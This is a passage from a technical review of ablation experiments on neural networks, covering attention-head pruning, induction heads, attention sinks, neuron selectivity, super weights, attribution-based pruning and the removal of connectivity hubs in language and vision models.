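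Heads that a trained model doesn't need may still have helped it learn. In preliminary experiments, Voita and colleagues got translations that scored 0.2 to 0.6 points higher by pruning a trained model than by training one from scratch with the same small number of heads.

*A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) explains theoretically why heads can be both specialised and dispensable. In the task it analyses, a model must recognise relations between items, and performance depends mainly on the total number of dimensions the heads use for matching. Dividing these dimensions among several heads keeps different relations from interfering, which encourages specialisation, but a head with too few dimensions can't represent a relation properly. A model with more total capacity than its task requires should have more heads than it needs.

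### Whether a striking attention pattern predicts necessity

Voita and colleagues also looked at what the surviving heads did. Some were positional, meaning that at least 90 per cent of the time they gave their highest weight to the word immediately before or after the current one. Others were syntactic and linked, for example, a verb to its subject. As the gates closed, heads with these functions were the last to be removed. A model reduced to 17 heads still had every function identified in the full model.

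In that encoder, a clear pattern was a good but imperfect sign of a head's importance. One head in the first layer scored far higher than the others in that layer under a method that traces the output back through the network, yet it rarely concentrated its attention on a single word. It tended to attend to the rarest words in the sentence.

Other researchers were already questioning whether attention explains a model's predictions at all, as Kadem and Zheng (2026) recount in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*. In 2019 Jain and Wallace found that very different attention weights could produce the same prediction, and Serrano and Smith found that removing the words with the highest weights often made little difference. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied by distinguishing a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a person, from a faithful one, which describes what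 the model does, and an attention plot can be plausible without being faithful.

The formula for *z*ₕ shows how this can happen. An attention plot displays only the weights *a*ⱼ. It doesn't show whether the vectors *v*ⱼ contain anything useful, whether *W*ₕ writes them in a direction that later components read, or whether another head has written the same information.

*Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (Gupta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes two heads in the same layer that had equally concentrated attention but different ablation effects. TabPFN-2.5 is a transformer that predicts a missing column of a table from examples in the same table. It has three heads per layer for combining columns. Gupta and colleagues gave it tables in which the target was *a* × *b* + *c* and measured how spread out each head's attention was, from 0 (all on one place) to 1 (spread evenly). In the first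 layer, heads 0 and 2 both scored 0.22. Ablating head 2 in that layer had an effect of 0.076 standard deviations, while ablating head 0 had almost none. The effect of ablating head 0 or head 1 did not exceed 0.016 in any layer.

In a second task with 50 columns, the first-layer scores were again nearly equal, at 0.22 and 0.24, and again only head 2 mattered in that layer. Its largest effect, however, was now in a much later layer. One such pair of heads is enough to show that selective attention does not guarantee necessity, but two artificial tasks can't show how often concentration is misleading.

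Transplanting head outputs also gave a different result from ablating the heads. Gupta and colleagues ran the model on altered inputs and restored one head's normal output at a time. At the layer where its effect was largest, each of the three heads changed the prediction by a similar amount, between 0.196 and 0.228 standard deviations. All three could influence the prediction, but ablation showed that the model depended notably on only one of them.

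Geneformer, a transformer trained on records of which genes are active in about 30 million individual cells, provided a larger test. Biologists have hoped to use its attention to infer which genes regulate which others. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, ranked Geneformer's 324 attention heads by how well their attention matched a database of known regulatory links, then zeroed the top-ranked heads.

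The score is based on laboratory experiments that suppressed one gene at a time. It is the probability that the model's attention ranks a gene that responded above one that didn't, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Heads removed | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.704 |
| Top 5 | 0.704 |
| Top 10 | 0.704 |
| Top 20 | 0.703 |
| Top 50 | 0.701 |
| 20 random heads | 0.697 |
| Bottom 5 | 0.706 |

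None of the four removals from the top of the ranking had a significant effect, but removing 20 random heads did. Kendiukhov concludes that the "regulatory" heads are less important for this prediction than random ones. Replacing their attention with uniform weights made no difference either.

Removing the heads still changed the model's own output scores 23 times as much as removing an equal number of random heads. The heads were unnecessary for one particular measurement, which has weaknesses. Removing random heads lowered the score by only 0.007, and a simple statistic that needs no model, how much each gene's activity varies between cells, scored 0.881 by itself.

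The layers the heads were removed from may also explain part of the result. The intact score of 0.704 is the one Kendiukhov gives for attention in layer 13, and removing all the heads in layer 14 left it exactly unchanged. If the score is computed from attention in layer 13, removing later heads cannot affect it. The match with known regulatory links was also strongest in late layers, so many top-ranked heads may have been in layers too late to affect the score, while random heads would have included more early ones. Comparing the top-ranked heads with random heads from the same layers would settle this. The experiment does not support the idea that regulatory-looking heads are necessary, and it is only weak evidence that they matter less than others.

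In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) found that attention heads with more convincing patterns were less necessary. They studied how language models distinguish the meanings of words such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They scored models by how well their representations of the word predicted people's judgments of whether two uses were related. In Pythia-14M, which has 14 million parameters, one head gave an average of 76 per cent of its attention to the word that settled the meaning. But this head was largely tracking the previous word, and in "friendly sort of lamb" it mostly attended to "of". In Pythia-410M, several heads attended to the informative word even when it was further away or a different part of speech.

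Rivière and Trott then zeroed the matrices that set the attention weights. In the small model, zeroing them in the chosen heads lowered the remaining share of the score by about 21 percentage points more than zeroing them in other heads in the same layer. In the larger model, zeroing them in six of the most consistent heads had a tiny effect on average, and no effect in the layer whose representations best predicted people's judgments. The larger model has 16 times as many heads, so other heads probably have overlapping functions.

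### Induction heads

Induction heads have an attention pattern with an obvious use. If a text contains "tree lamp" and later "tree" again, they help the model to predict "lamp". In the standard account, this takes two heads in different layers:

1. At "lamp", a previous-token head attends to "tree" and adds a record to the residual stream that the preceding word was "tree".
2. At the second "tree", an induction head in a later layer compares the current word with these records. The record at "lamp" matches, so the head attends there.
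3. The induction head copies the identity of "lamp" into the stream, which makes "lamp" more likely as the next word.

According to Rivière and Trott, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) showed that induction heads appear during training at about the time models become much better at using earlier text, and that removing these heads impairs this ability.

In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) tested how much of the copying depends on the most typical induction heads. Each prompt was a block of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. A model can predict the second block by copying but can't predict the first, so the difference between its average losses on the two blocks measures copying. Wang picked the five heads in each model that attended most strongly to the token after the current token's earlier occurrence, and replaced their outputs with averages.

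Wang also removed a larger group, found from the weights alone. If *W* is the matrix through which one head writes to the residual stream and *R* the matrix through which a later head reads from it, then

*C* = ‖*RW*‖ / (‖*R*‖ ‖*W*‖)

measures how well the two are matched, where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Wang linked the pairs with exceptionally high values and divided the resulting network into communities of closely linked heads. In each model, one community contained most or all of the five typical induction heads. The table shows the percentage of copying that each removal destroyed. The last two columns are medians of five random draws, each as large as the whole community.

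| Model | Heads in community | Five typical heads | Community without them | Whole community | Random, same layers | Random, outside community |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 of 144 | 60.8 | 72.9 | 94.7 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 of 384 | 4.7 | 75.4 | 93.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| GPT-2 large | 184 of 720 | 3.6 | 102.0 | 108.5 | 20.3 | 23.9 |
| GPT-Neo | 32 of 144 | 63.7 | 100.5 | 101.3 | 97.1 | 63.5 |
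| Pythia-160M | 25 of 144 | 60.0 | 92.1 | 86.2 | 27.4 | 6.9 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 of 1,024 | 41.3 | 96.9 | 97.1 | 90.5 | 2.9 |

Values above 100 mean that the repeated block had become harder to predict than the first one.

Removing the five typical heads never abolished copying, and in two models it had little effect. Other heads may compensate, or larger models may have more than five induction heads, so that most were still in place. Model size can't fully explain the results, though, because the largest model lost 41.3 per cent.

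The results for whole communities are much less uniform once the controls are taken into account. In GPT-Neo, removing random heads from the same layers destroyed almost as much copying as removing the community did, and Wang treats that model as a caveat rather than as evidence. In Pythia-2.8B, the community includes more than half the heads in 17 layers, so the layer-matched random sets had to include community heads, which made up half of the sets. Removing random heads from outside the community destroyed only 2.9 per cent of copying, but those heads were not matched by layer. In GPT-2 large, removing the community also raised the loss on ordinary text by 4.8 nats, which is severe general damage. The evidence is strongest for GPT-2 small and medium, where both controls destroyed less than 3 per cent of copying.

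In GPT-2 small, Wang also removed parts of the community separately. L4H11, a previous-token head in the fifth layer, has the highest coefficient *C*, computed from the weights alone, with all five induction heads in the channel that determines where they attend. Yet removing it reduced copying by only 1.9 per cent. Removing the 24 other non-induction heads in the community reduced copying by 13.5 per cent, which is unremarkable, since removing one random set of the same size reduced it by 36.1 per cent. When Wang removed L4H11 and those 24 heads together, copying fell by 72.9 per cent. Some of the 24 can probably do L4H11's job when it is missing.

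The most typical heads do not necessarily have the largest individual effects. Four of the five heads that Huang selected by ablation in GPT-2 small, on a task of copying short word lists, are in the first two layers. All five of Wang's are in the sixth to eighth layers, so the two selections share at most one head. Huang ablated heads with zeros rather than averages and used much shorter prompts, which may account for some of the difference. An early head can also be necessary for copying without copying anything itself, if it prepares what the later heads use.

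Copying repeated tokens is only a small part of in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. After seeing "hot: cold, tall: short", a model can answer "wet" with "dry", although "dry" doesn't appear earlier. Gupta and colleagues cite Todd and colleagues (2024) and Yin and Steinhardt (2025), who attribute this ability in language models to function vector heads. These heads produce a representation of the task, such as "give the opposite", that experimenters can move to other prompts. Wang's random tokens contain no such task, so the experiment can't show which heads are necessary for this wider ability.

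### Attention sinks and dormant heads

Some heads put most of their attention weight on a token that carries no useful information, often the marker at the start of the text. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. A head is dormant on a given input when most of its attention weight goes to a sink.

Sinks make sense given how heads compute their weights. A head gives each position a score *s*ⱼ and converts the scores with the softmax function:

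*a*ⱼ = exp(*s*ⱼ) / (exp(*s*₁) + exp(*s*₂) + … + exp(*s*ᵢ)).

A head's attention weights always add up to 1, so it can't attend to nothing. Suppose a head has 100 positions to read and none is relevant. If all the scores are 0, it adds the average of 100 irrelevant vectors to the residual stream. If the first token scores 10 and the rest score 0, the first token receives 99.6 per cent of the weight. When the vector the head reads from this attention sink is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing to the stream.

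*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) studies a simplified mathematical model of attention. With ordinary softmax, heads that don't focus on the relevant token have to focus on irrelevant ones. A variant called softmax-1 reduced this stray attention by adding 1 to the denominator, which lets all of a head's weights shrink towards zero together. In the same model, the number of heads that could be removed without much loss was roughly the total number of heads minus the number of features to detect, so with eight heads and three features, about five would be spare.

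The effect of removing a dormant head depends on the replacement value. In a left-to-right model, the first token can't receive information from later tokens. If that token is always the same marker, a head that attends only to it outputs the same vector on every input. Zero ablation removes this constant output, while mean ablation leaves it in place. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* reported that removing such heads leaves accuracy close to normal, which suggests that their constant outputs are usually small or unimportant.

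A head can be inactive on one kind of text and active on another, so a head that responds only to function names in code would look unnecessary in a test on news articles.

A dormant head also differs from a redundant one in that it adds little or nothing that varies with the input. Ablating either may have zero effect, but an experimenter can tell them apart by measuring how much *z*ₕ*W*ₕ varies between inputs.

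### How necessity changes during training

The set of heads that a model needs changes during training. Michel and colleagues pruned a smaller translation model after successive epochs, or passes through its training data. In the first two epochs, performance fell in proportion to the number of heads removed, so most heads mattered about equally. From the tenth epoch on, they could remove up to 40 per cent of the heads and keep 85 to 90 per cent of the score, so the model had come to depend on some heads much more than on others.

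*Marginals Before Conditionals* (Sahasrabudhe, 2026) reports a more abrupt change in a transformer with four layers of four heads. The model sees a string of characters that has several possible answers, followed by a short selector that determines which one is correct. With 20 possible answers, the best a model can do while ignoring the selector is to give each answer a probability of 1/20, for a loss of log 20, or about 3.00 nats. The loss reached roughly this level within a few hundred training steps and stayed there for thousands more, then fell sharply to nearly zero when the model learned to use the selector.

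Sahasrabudhe zeroed each of the 16 heads before, during and after this transition, in one model with 10 possible answers per string and one with 20. The same first-layer head had the largest effect at every stage. Before the transition, removing it raised the loss by 0.019 nats in one model and 0.022 in the other. During the transition, removing it raised the loss by 1.41 and 1.72 nats. Removing any one of the other three first-layer heads at that stage raised the loss by 1.03 to 1.30 nats, while removing a second-layer head changed it by about 0.1. After the transition, removing any one of the four first-layer heads raised the loss by 3.13 to 3.69 nats.

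Sahasrabudhe also shuffled the selectors between examples, which gives the model the wrong selector without removing any component. Shuffling began to affect the output about halfway through the wait for the transition, well before the loss fell. So although ablation had only a small effect early on, the selector was influencing the model's predictions before it had improved them much.

The final effects are too large to come from losing the selector alone. With 20 answers, a model that lost only the selector would have a loss of about 3.00 nats, but removing a first-layer head raised the loss to about 3.3–3.7. The head may also have carried information about the string, or replacing its output with unnatural zeros may have made the model confident in wrong answers. Sahasrabudhe acknowledges the problem with zeros and suggests mean ablation as a better test. The model has only about 600,000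 parameters, and most of the experiments used a single random starting point.

Importance can also shift from one head to another during training. In Pythia-14M, Rivière and Trott found that one of their two chosen heads mattered more early in training and its neighbour in the same layer mattered more later. They tentatively call this "passing the baton". In the later layers of Pythia-410M, removing the chosen heads did more harm than removing control heads only at training step 1,000, when the model's ability to tell meanings apart was improving quickly. By the end of training, removing either group had indistinguishable effects in these layers, even though the chosen heads still attended to the informative words.

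## Removing single neurons and weights

Ablating a neuron removes much less than ablating an attention head, because a neuron outputs one number per token while a head in GPT-2 small outputs 64. Yet some neurons respond so clearly to one thing, such as beds in photographs, that people readily assume the network cannot recognise it without them.

### Class selectivity

The best-known test of this assumption used image classifiers that are small by present standards. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, studied units, by which they meant either single neurons or feature maps. A feature map is the output of one small filter applied at every position in an image. They measured how strongly each unit preferred one class of image:

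selectivity = (μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂),

where μ₁ is the unit's average activation on its preferred class and μ₂ its average on all the others. A unit that averages 9 on cats and 1 on everything else scores 0.8. The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to all classes and 1 for a unit that responds to only one.

A unit with a low selectivity score can still be informative. Suppose there are ten equally common classes, and a unit's activation is 4 on five of them and 0 on the rest. Its selectivity is only 0.38, but its activation halves the number of possible classes, which is one bit of information. A unit that responds to a single class scores 1 but provides only 0.47 bits on average. Morcos and colleagues acknowledged this problem and got similar results when they repeated their analysis with a direct measure of information.

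They then set each unit to zero, one at a time, and measured the loss on test images. In a small network that reads handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and its ablation effect was only 0.095. In an 11-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less harm. Nearly all of this negative correlation came from the early layers. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, removing highly selective units did no more harm than removing unselective ones.

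The method partly explains the result. Activations in these networks can't be negative, so a unit with a selectivity of 1 is already at zero on every image outside its preferred class, and zeroing it has no effect on those images. With 1,000 equally common classes, the ablation can affect only one image in a thousand, so the average loss may hardly change even if the network can no longer recognise that class.

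### Damage to individual classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, looked for damage to individual classes that overall accuracy hides. One of their networks was AlexNet, a 2012 design, which they trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of place. Removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. A 23-point loss in one of 365 classes lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

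For more than half the units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, removing the unit alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 percentage points. Some of the smaller drops may be due to chance, because Zhou and colleagues picked the class with the largest drop out of 365 for each unit and had only 200 test images per class. But chance can't explain why the affected classes matched what the units responded to.

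Selectivity predicted this worst-class damage better than it predicted overall damage, but Barrett and colleagues pointed out that the relationship was still weak. One reason may be that several units contribute to recognising each class. Zhou and colleagues removed units one at a time, choosing whichever most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing the first five lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points on average, and removing the first ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random units had a negligible effect.

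### Training networks to be less selective

A trained network may depend on its bed unit even though it could have learned to recognise bedrooms without one. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested this second possibility by changing selectivity during training. They added a term to the loss:

loss = classification loss − α × (average selectivity of the units).

Training penalises selective units when α is negative and rewards them when it is positive. In an 18-layer residual network trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, a moderate penalty reduced average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised test accuracy from 51.57 to 53.60 per cent. A stronger penalty reduced selectivity to 0.12 and left accuracy about the same as with no penalty. A 20-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 lost only about 2 percentage points of accuracy when its selectivity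 fell to a twentieth of the usual level. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy in every network tested.

Leavitt and Morcos also tested whether the penalty had just moved selectivity from single units into combinations of units. They searched for the most selective weighted combinations and found that these had become less selective too.

These results are compatible with the damage that Zhou and colleagues found in networks that had already learned to rely on selective units. Selectivity may also matter more at some stages of training than at others. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) concludes that it is important for learning during the first epochs, which Leavitt and Morcos could not have shown because they compared finished networks.

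### Units that resemble spatial cells

Neuroscientists have named several types of brain cell after what makes them fire. A place cell fires when an animal is in a particular location, a head-direction cell when it faces a particular way, and a border cell when it is near a wall. In *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, Luo, Mok and Love (2024) looked for similar units in object-recognition networks that had never learned to navigate. They found many, including in untrained networks with random weights.

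They then excluded the units that looked most like spatial cells and could still decode spatial information, such as location, from the others. The untrained networks make this less surprising. An image contains information about location because what a viewer sees depends on where the viewer stands. Even random layers can preserve much of that information in many units at once.

Decoding from the remaining units is a different test from ablating a unit and measuring the network's behaviour. It shows whether the remaining units contain the information, much as retraining shows whether a network can manage without a part. A decoder that had learned to rely on the excluded units might have failed without them. Object recognition also doesn't require the network to report its location, so there was no navigation to disrupt. Luo and colleagues' result is good evidence that cells with a clear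 spatial response need not be the only cells that carry spatial information, but it can't show that an animal would navigate equally well without them.

### Super weights and massive activations

In 2024 Mengxia Yu and colleagues described single weights, which they called super weights, whose removal ruins a language model. Zeroing one of the roughly 7 billion weights in Llama-7B raised perplexity by orders of magnitude and reduced accuracy on standard tests to the level of guessing. Removing thousands of other unusually large weights, some of them larger than the super weight, did little harm.

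The damage spreads from one weight to the whole network in three steps:

1. The super weight is in the last matrix of an early MLP block. It multiplies an activation that is already large and so writes an enormous value into one dimension of the residual stream, typically at the first token.
2. Later layers add to the stream but barely change this value, so it persists through most of the network.
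3. Attention heads in those layers come to treat the token as an attention sink.

Also in 2024, Mingjie Sun and colleagues called these enormous values massive activations. Some were about 100,000 times as large as a typical activation, yet they hardly varied from one input to another, like the neuron whose activation is always close to 10. Setting a handful of them to zero made a model useless, but setting them to their averages left its performance almost unchanged.

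A super weight does more than produce a massive activation. When Yu and colleagues removed the weight but restored the activation, the model regained only part of its lost accuracy. They also found that models without their super weights gave much more probability to common words such as "the".

*The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports that masking just three neurons can wreck a language model's performance, based on tests of 21 models with up to 72 billion parameters. In Gemma-7B, this raised perplexity from 9.98 to 6.25 × 10²¹. A model that gave each of Gemma's roughly 256,000 tokens the same probability would have a perplexity of only about 256,000. The damaged model was therefore assigning high probability to wrong tokens, which points to spoofing more than to lost information. Replacing the three neurons' activations with their averages would help to distinguish between these explanations.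 However, Louis Owen and colleagues found in 2025 that suppressing massive activations did not always make perplexity explode or test scores collapse.

### Predicting the ablation effect

Researchers also use scores that take little compute to estimate which neurons matter. Zhou and colleagues found that, of the attributes they tested, only the summed size of a unit's weights predicted the loss of overall accuracy. It also predicted damage to individual classes. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found that a unit's incoming weights indicated its importance. Another simple score is the unit's average activation.

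Neither score takes account of what the rest of the network does with the unit's output. Gradient attribution does, by estimating the effect of setting an activation *h* to zero as

Δ ≈ −*h* × ∂*L*/∂*h*.

If a neuron has an activation of 10 and the loss changes by 0.001 per unit of activation, removing the neuron would change the loss by an estimated 0.01. For a neuron with an activation of 0.5 and a loss change of 0.4 per unit, the estimate is 0.2. Ranking the two neurons by activation would wrongly put the first one ahead.

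The slope can mislead if it changes as the neuron's value goes to zero. Suppose the neuron's value *h* is 3, and the output equals *h* but is capped at 1. A small change in *h* has no effect, so the slope is zero, but removing the neuron lowers the output from 1 to 0. Integrated gradients (IG) averages the slope along the path from zero to the current value. Here the average is ⅓, and multiplying it by 3 gives the correct effect of 1. A related method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), starts from the output and divides the credit for it among the units of each earlier layer in turn.

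Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, compared such scores in five language models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. They ablated rows of weight matrices. Each row contains the weights that produce one output number, so zeroing the row removes that output. The output may be a neuron's activation, part of what an attention head reads, or part of what a block writes to the residual stream. Llama-3.1-8B has about 1.38 million such rows.

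For each score, they ranked all of a model's rows together, zeroed the lowest-scoring ones and measured perplexity without retraining. For Wanda, they added up the scores of the individual weights in each row. If a score is good, removing the lowest-scoring rows should do little harm. The intact perplexity was 10.6 for Llama-3.1-8B and 19.0 for Gemma-3-12B.

| Score used to choose rows | Llama, 5% removed | Llama, 30% removed | Gemma, 5% removed | Gemma, 30% removed |
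|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 5,647 | 762,286 | 34.5 | 3.16 billion |
| Weight magnitude | 91,800 | 1.05 million | 186,000 | 316,743 |
| Wanda | 77,800 | 360,083 | 19.0 | 907,000 |
| Average activation | 4,175 | 139,874 | 19.0 | 188 million |
| LRP | 71.3 | 830 | 26.1 | 514 |
| IG | 13.3 | 97.8 | 45.1 | 135 |

At 30 per cent removal, the two attribution methods were far better than the rest in all five models. Combining their rankings lowered Llama's perplexity further, to 66.1. At 5 per cent, however, Wanda and average activation identified rows that could be removed from Gemma without measurable harm, while removing the rows chosen by either attribution method did some damage. The best method therefore depends on the model and on how much is removed.

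In Llama, choosing what to remove by weight magnitude did worse than choosing at random at 5 per cent removal, although it had worked well in image networks. This is possibly because typical weight sizes differ between kinds of matrix, so a single ranking may take too many rows from one kind. A single ranking would also put Wanda at a disadvantage, and its developers designed it to choose individual weights, not whole rows.

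Much of LRP's advantage seems to come from choosing the right layers. As a control, Eswar and colleagues removed random rows from Llama, taking as many from each layer as an attribution method had. With LRP's per-layer counts, perplexity was 459, lower than the 830 from removing the rows LRP chose. With IG's counts, it was 1,301, compared with 97.8 for the rows IG chose. IG evidently identified dispensable rows within layers, but this control provides no evidence that LRP did.

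An importance score can also be consistent but inaccurate. Wanda ranked Llama's rows almost identically whether it used 8 text samples or 128 (rank correlation 0.9998), yet the model's performance collapsed when the lowest-ranked rows were removed. LRP's rankings were less consistent (rank correlation 0.913) but much better at identifying which rows could be removed.

Eswar and colleagues also removed the highest-ranked rows first. Removing the 5 per cent of Llama's rows with the largest average activations raised perplexity to 715,000, compared with 653,000 for IG's top rows. The difference means little, because both figures are well above the roughly 128,000 that Llama would score by giving every token the same probability. Large activations were a good sign that Llama depended on a row, but activation size was a poor guide to which rows could be removed safely.

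Random removal had very uneven effects. Removing 5 per cent of Llama's rows gave an average perplexity of 5,647 in one set of three random draws and 101 in another. This could happen if a few rows are indispensable and the damage depends on whether a draw includes them.

Gradients also help when grouping neurons into communities. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) finds that scores combining activation with gradient work much better than activation alone, but this comparison measures how much the communities cover, not the effect of removing them.

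### Information spread over many neurons

Suppose that 100 neurons all carry the same signal, 1 for "cat" and 0 for "no cat", and the network classifies an image as a cat if their average exceeds ½. Zeroing one neuron lowers the average on cat images to 0.99. Zeroing 49 lowers it to 0.51, so the classification is still correct. No single neuron is necessary, even though the classification depends on the signal they share. Projecting out the direction in which all 100 neurons rise and fall together removes that signal completely, and the network never classifies an image as a cat.

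The conclusion therefore depends on whether the experimenter removes a neuron, a group of neurons or a direction. In this distributed code, a neuron is the wrong unit for testing whether the network needs information about cats. Many neurons in real networks carry parts of several signals. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* reports that even the neurons most strongly associated with one concept also respond to others, often with activations in a different range. Removing such a neuron may slightly weaken several concepts without deleting any of them.

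How much a network depends on individual units varies with what it has learned. Morcos and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which forced them to memorise the answers. These networks lost accuracy faster as units were removed than networks trained on the correct labels. Of 200 networks trained on the same correctly labelled images, the five that did best on new images withstood ablation better than the five that did worst. Morcos and colleagues suggest that memorising uses more of a network's capacity, so a random ablation is more likely to remove something it needs.

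In language models, the effect of a single neuron can be too small to measure. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, ablated MLP neurons in a 1.5-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning, and measured the change in loss on the reasoning text. The median effect of one neuron was 0.000024 nats, less than the 0.0001 from a sham change as small as a rounding error. Mishra also ranked the neurons separately on two halves of the data. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.059 for single neurons, compared with 0.367 for groups of 30 and 0.781 for groups of 100.

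For 50 groups of 100 neurons, Mishra then compared the change in loss from removing the whole group with the sum of the changes from removing each neuron alone. The sum was negative for every group, which would mean that removing the neurons lowers the loss, but removing the whole group raised it in 90 per cent of cases. Mishra concludes that the neurons' effects cancel out. This conclusion is less certain than the lack of repeatable rankings, because it relies on adding up effects that Mishra had found too small to measure. A slight bias in each measurement, added up 100 times, could also make every sum negative.

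Ablating a larger group of selected neurons can still have only a slightly greater effect than ablating random ones. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, mean-ablating the units most responsive to grammatical agreement lowered accuracy on agreement by an average of 7.88 per cent, compared with 5.82 per cent for random units.

A group of neurons may also influence the output without being necessary for it. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (2021) found that, in most tests, removing about 400 of the roughly 770 neurons in one layer did not increase errors. Shifting the values of a fairly small number of neurons to indicate a different grammatical property caused more errors, and these were closer to the errors expected from changing that property.

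## Removing highly connected units

In 2000 the physicists Réka Albert, Hawoong Jeong and Albert-László Barabási simulated the loss of nodes from networks such as the internet, in which a few nodes have very many connections and most have few. Removing random nodes did little harm, but removing a small percentage of the most connected ones broke the network into fragments. Their result suggests that highly connected units in a neural network should be necessary too. However, they measured whether the surviving nodes could still reach one another, and a trained neural network's task may need only a few of the routes between its units.

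### Four measures of connectivity

This example uses a small network that reports an object's colour and shape. The colour input C connects to units H and P, which each pass the colour to the output O. The shape input S connects to unit B, which passes the shape to O. H also connects to three units, X, Y and Z, which have no outgoing connections. P's two connections each have a weight of 3, and all the others have a weight of 1.

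Researchers can measure how well connected each unit is in several ways:

- **Degree** is the number of connections a unit has.
- **Strength** is the sum of the sizes of their weights.
- **Betweenness** is the number of pairs of other units whose shortest route runs through the unit. If a pair has two equally short routes, each counts as a half.
- **Eigenvector centrality** gives more credit for connections to units that are themselves central. The scores *x* satisfy λ*x*ᵢ = the sum of *x*ⱼ over all neighbours *j* of unit *i*, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the table of connections.

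The last two measures here ignore weights and directions, and the eigenvector scores are scaled so that H has a score of 1.

| Unit | Degree | Strength | Betweenness | Eigenvector centrality | Lost if removed alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 5 | 5 | 19.5 | 1.00 | Nothing |
| P | 2 | 6 | 1.5 | 0.53 | Nothing |
| B | 2 | 2 | 7 | 0.35 | Shape |
| X | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.39 | Nothing |

H ranks first on three of the four measures, but the colour still reaches the output through P when H is removed. B has only two connections, yet it is the only route for the shape. P also has two, so degree can't distinguish a dispensable unit from a necessary one.

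Betweenness does separate B from P but still ranks H far above both. Of H's 19.5 points, 18 come from routes that start or end at X, Y or Z, which the network doesn't need for its task. Eigenvector centrality even ranks B below X, a dead end, because X is attached to the hub.

### What counts as a connection

To draw such a graph for an artificial network, researchers must decide what counts as a connection. They can use the weights, correlations between activations, or measured causal effects.

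In a transformer, every attention head writes to the residual stream and every head in a later layer reads from it, so a head's number of connections would reflect little more than its layer. Researchers can learn more by measuring how well one head's output matches another's input, as Wang did for GPT-2 small. But a good match shows only that a signal could pass between them. The head that best matched all five induction heads was a hub by this measure, yet removing it alone hardly affected copying.

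A correlation graph connects neurons whose activations rise and fall together. If one input drives three neurons in the same layer, all three may be perfectly correlated, giving each a degree of 2, although no signal passes between them. A neuron whose activation is always 10 has no connections in this graph, yet setting it to zero may do great damage.

Researchers build a graph of causal effects by changing one component and measuring how another responds. This comes closest to what ablation tests, but the result depends on the prompts and the replacement value, and changing a component may have little measurable effect if another can take over its function. Gradients can be used to estimate these effects with less computation, but the estimates are less reliable.

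Neuroscientists call these three kinds of graph structural, functional and effective connectivity. *A Path Already Walked* (2026), a position paper without experiments, argues that their methods can be useful for transformers only if researchers state exactly what they are measuring. They should say which components are the units, how effects become connections, which prompts they used, and which behaviour the graph should predict. They also have to decide how to treat negative effects, whether to keep each connection's direction, and how weak a connection must be before they drop it. Each choice can change which units look like hubs.

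Researchers also need a null model, which is a set of random graphs that share the real graph's basic features. Take the claim that a network has a "rich club", a core of hubs that are closely connected to one another. Let Φ(*k*) be the share of possible connections that exist among units with a degree above *k*. If hubs have 60 per cent of the possible connections with one another, they may look like a special core. But units with many connections will often connect to one another by chance. The relevant number is therefore

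Φ(*k*) / Φ(*k*) in random graphs in which every unit keeps its degree.

If the random graphs average 55 per cent, the ratio is only 1.09. *A Path Already Walked* proposes that the null model for a transformer should also preserve layer order. It would reject the rich-club claim if the ratio did not exceed 1, or if the overlap between the hubs and the components found to be important on separate data were no greater than chance predicts.

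### Zeroing correlation hubs in language models

The largest reported effects of removing hubs from language models come from correlation graphs. In *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They call each number in a layer's hidden state a "neuron", so zeroing one removes everything that the earlier layers have written to that dimension of the residual stream.

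The researchers built a graph that linked neurons in the same layer by how closely their activations correlated across the tokens of a text. They then zeroed 1 per cent of the neurons in the middle layer and measured accuracy on MMLU. Removing random neurons lowered accuracy by less than 1 per cent, while removing the most active neurons lowered it by at least 20 per cent. Removing the neurons with the highest degree lowered it the most, by 45.4 per cent in the smallest model, 57.5, 61.6 and 66.6 per cent in the next three, and 69.8 per cent in the largest.

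The larger models may have lost more points only because they started with higher scores. The intact models score from about 47 per cent to about 80 per cent on MMLU, depending on size. If the reported losses are measured from those scores, all five models fell to about 25 per cent, the level expected from guessing. The figures therefore don't show that larger models depend more on their hubs.

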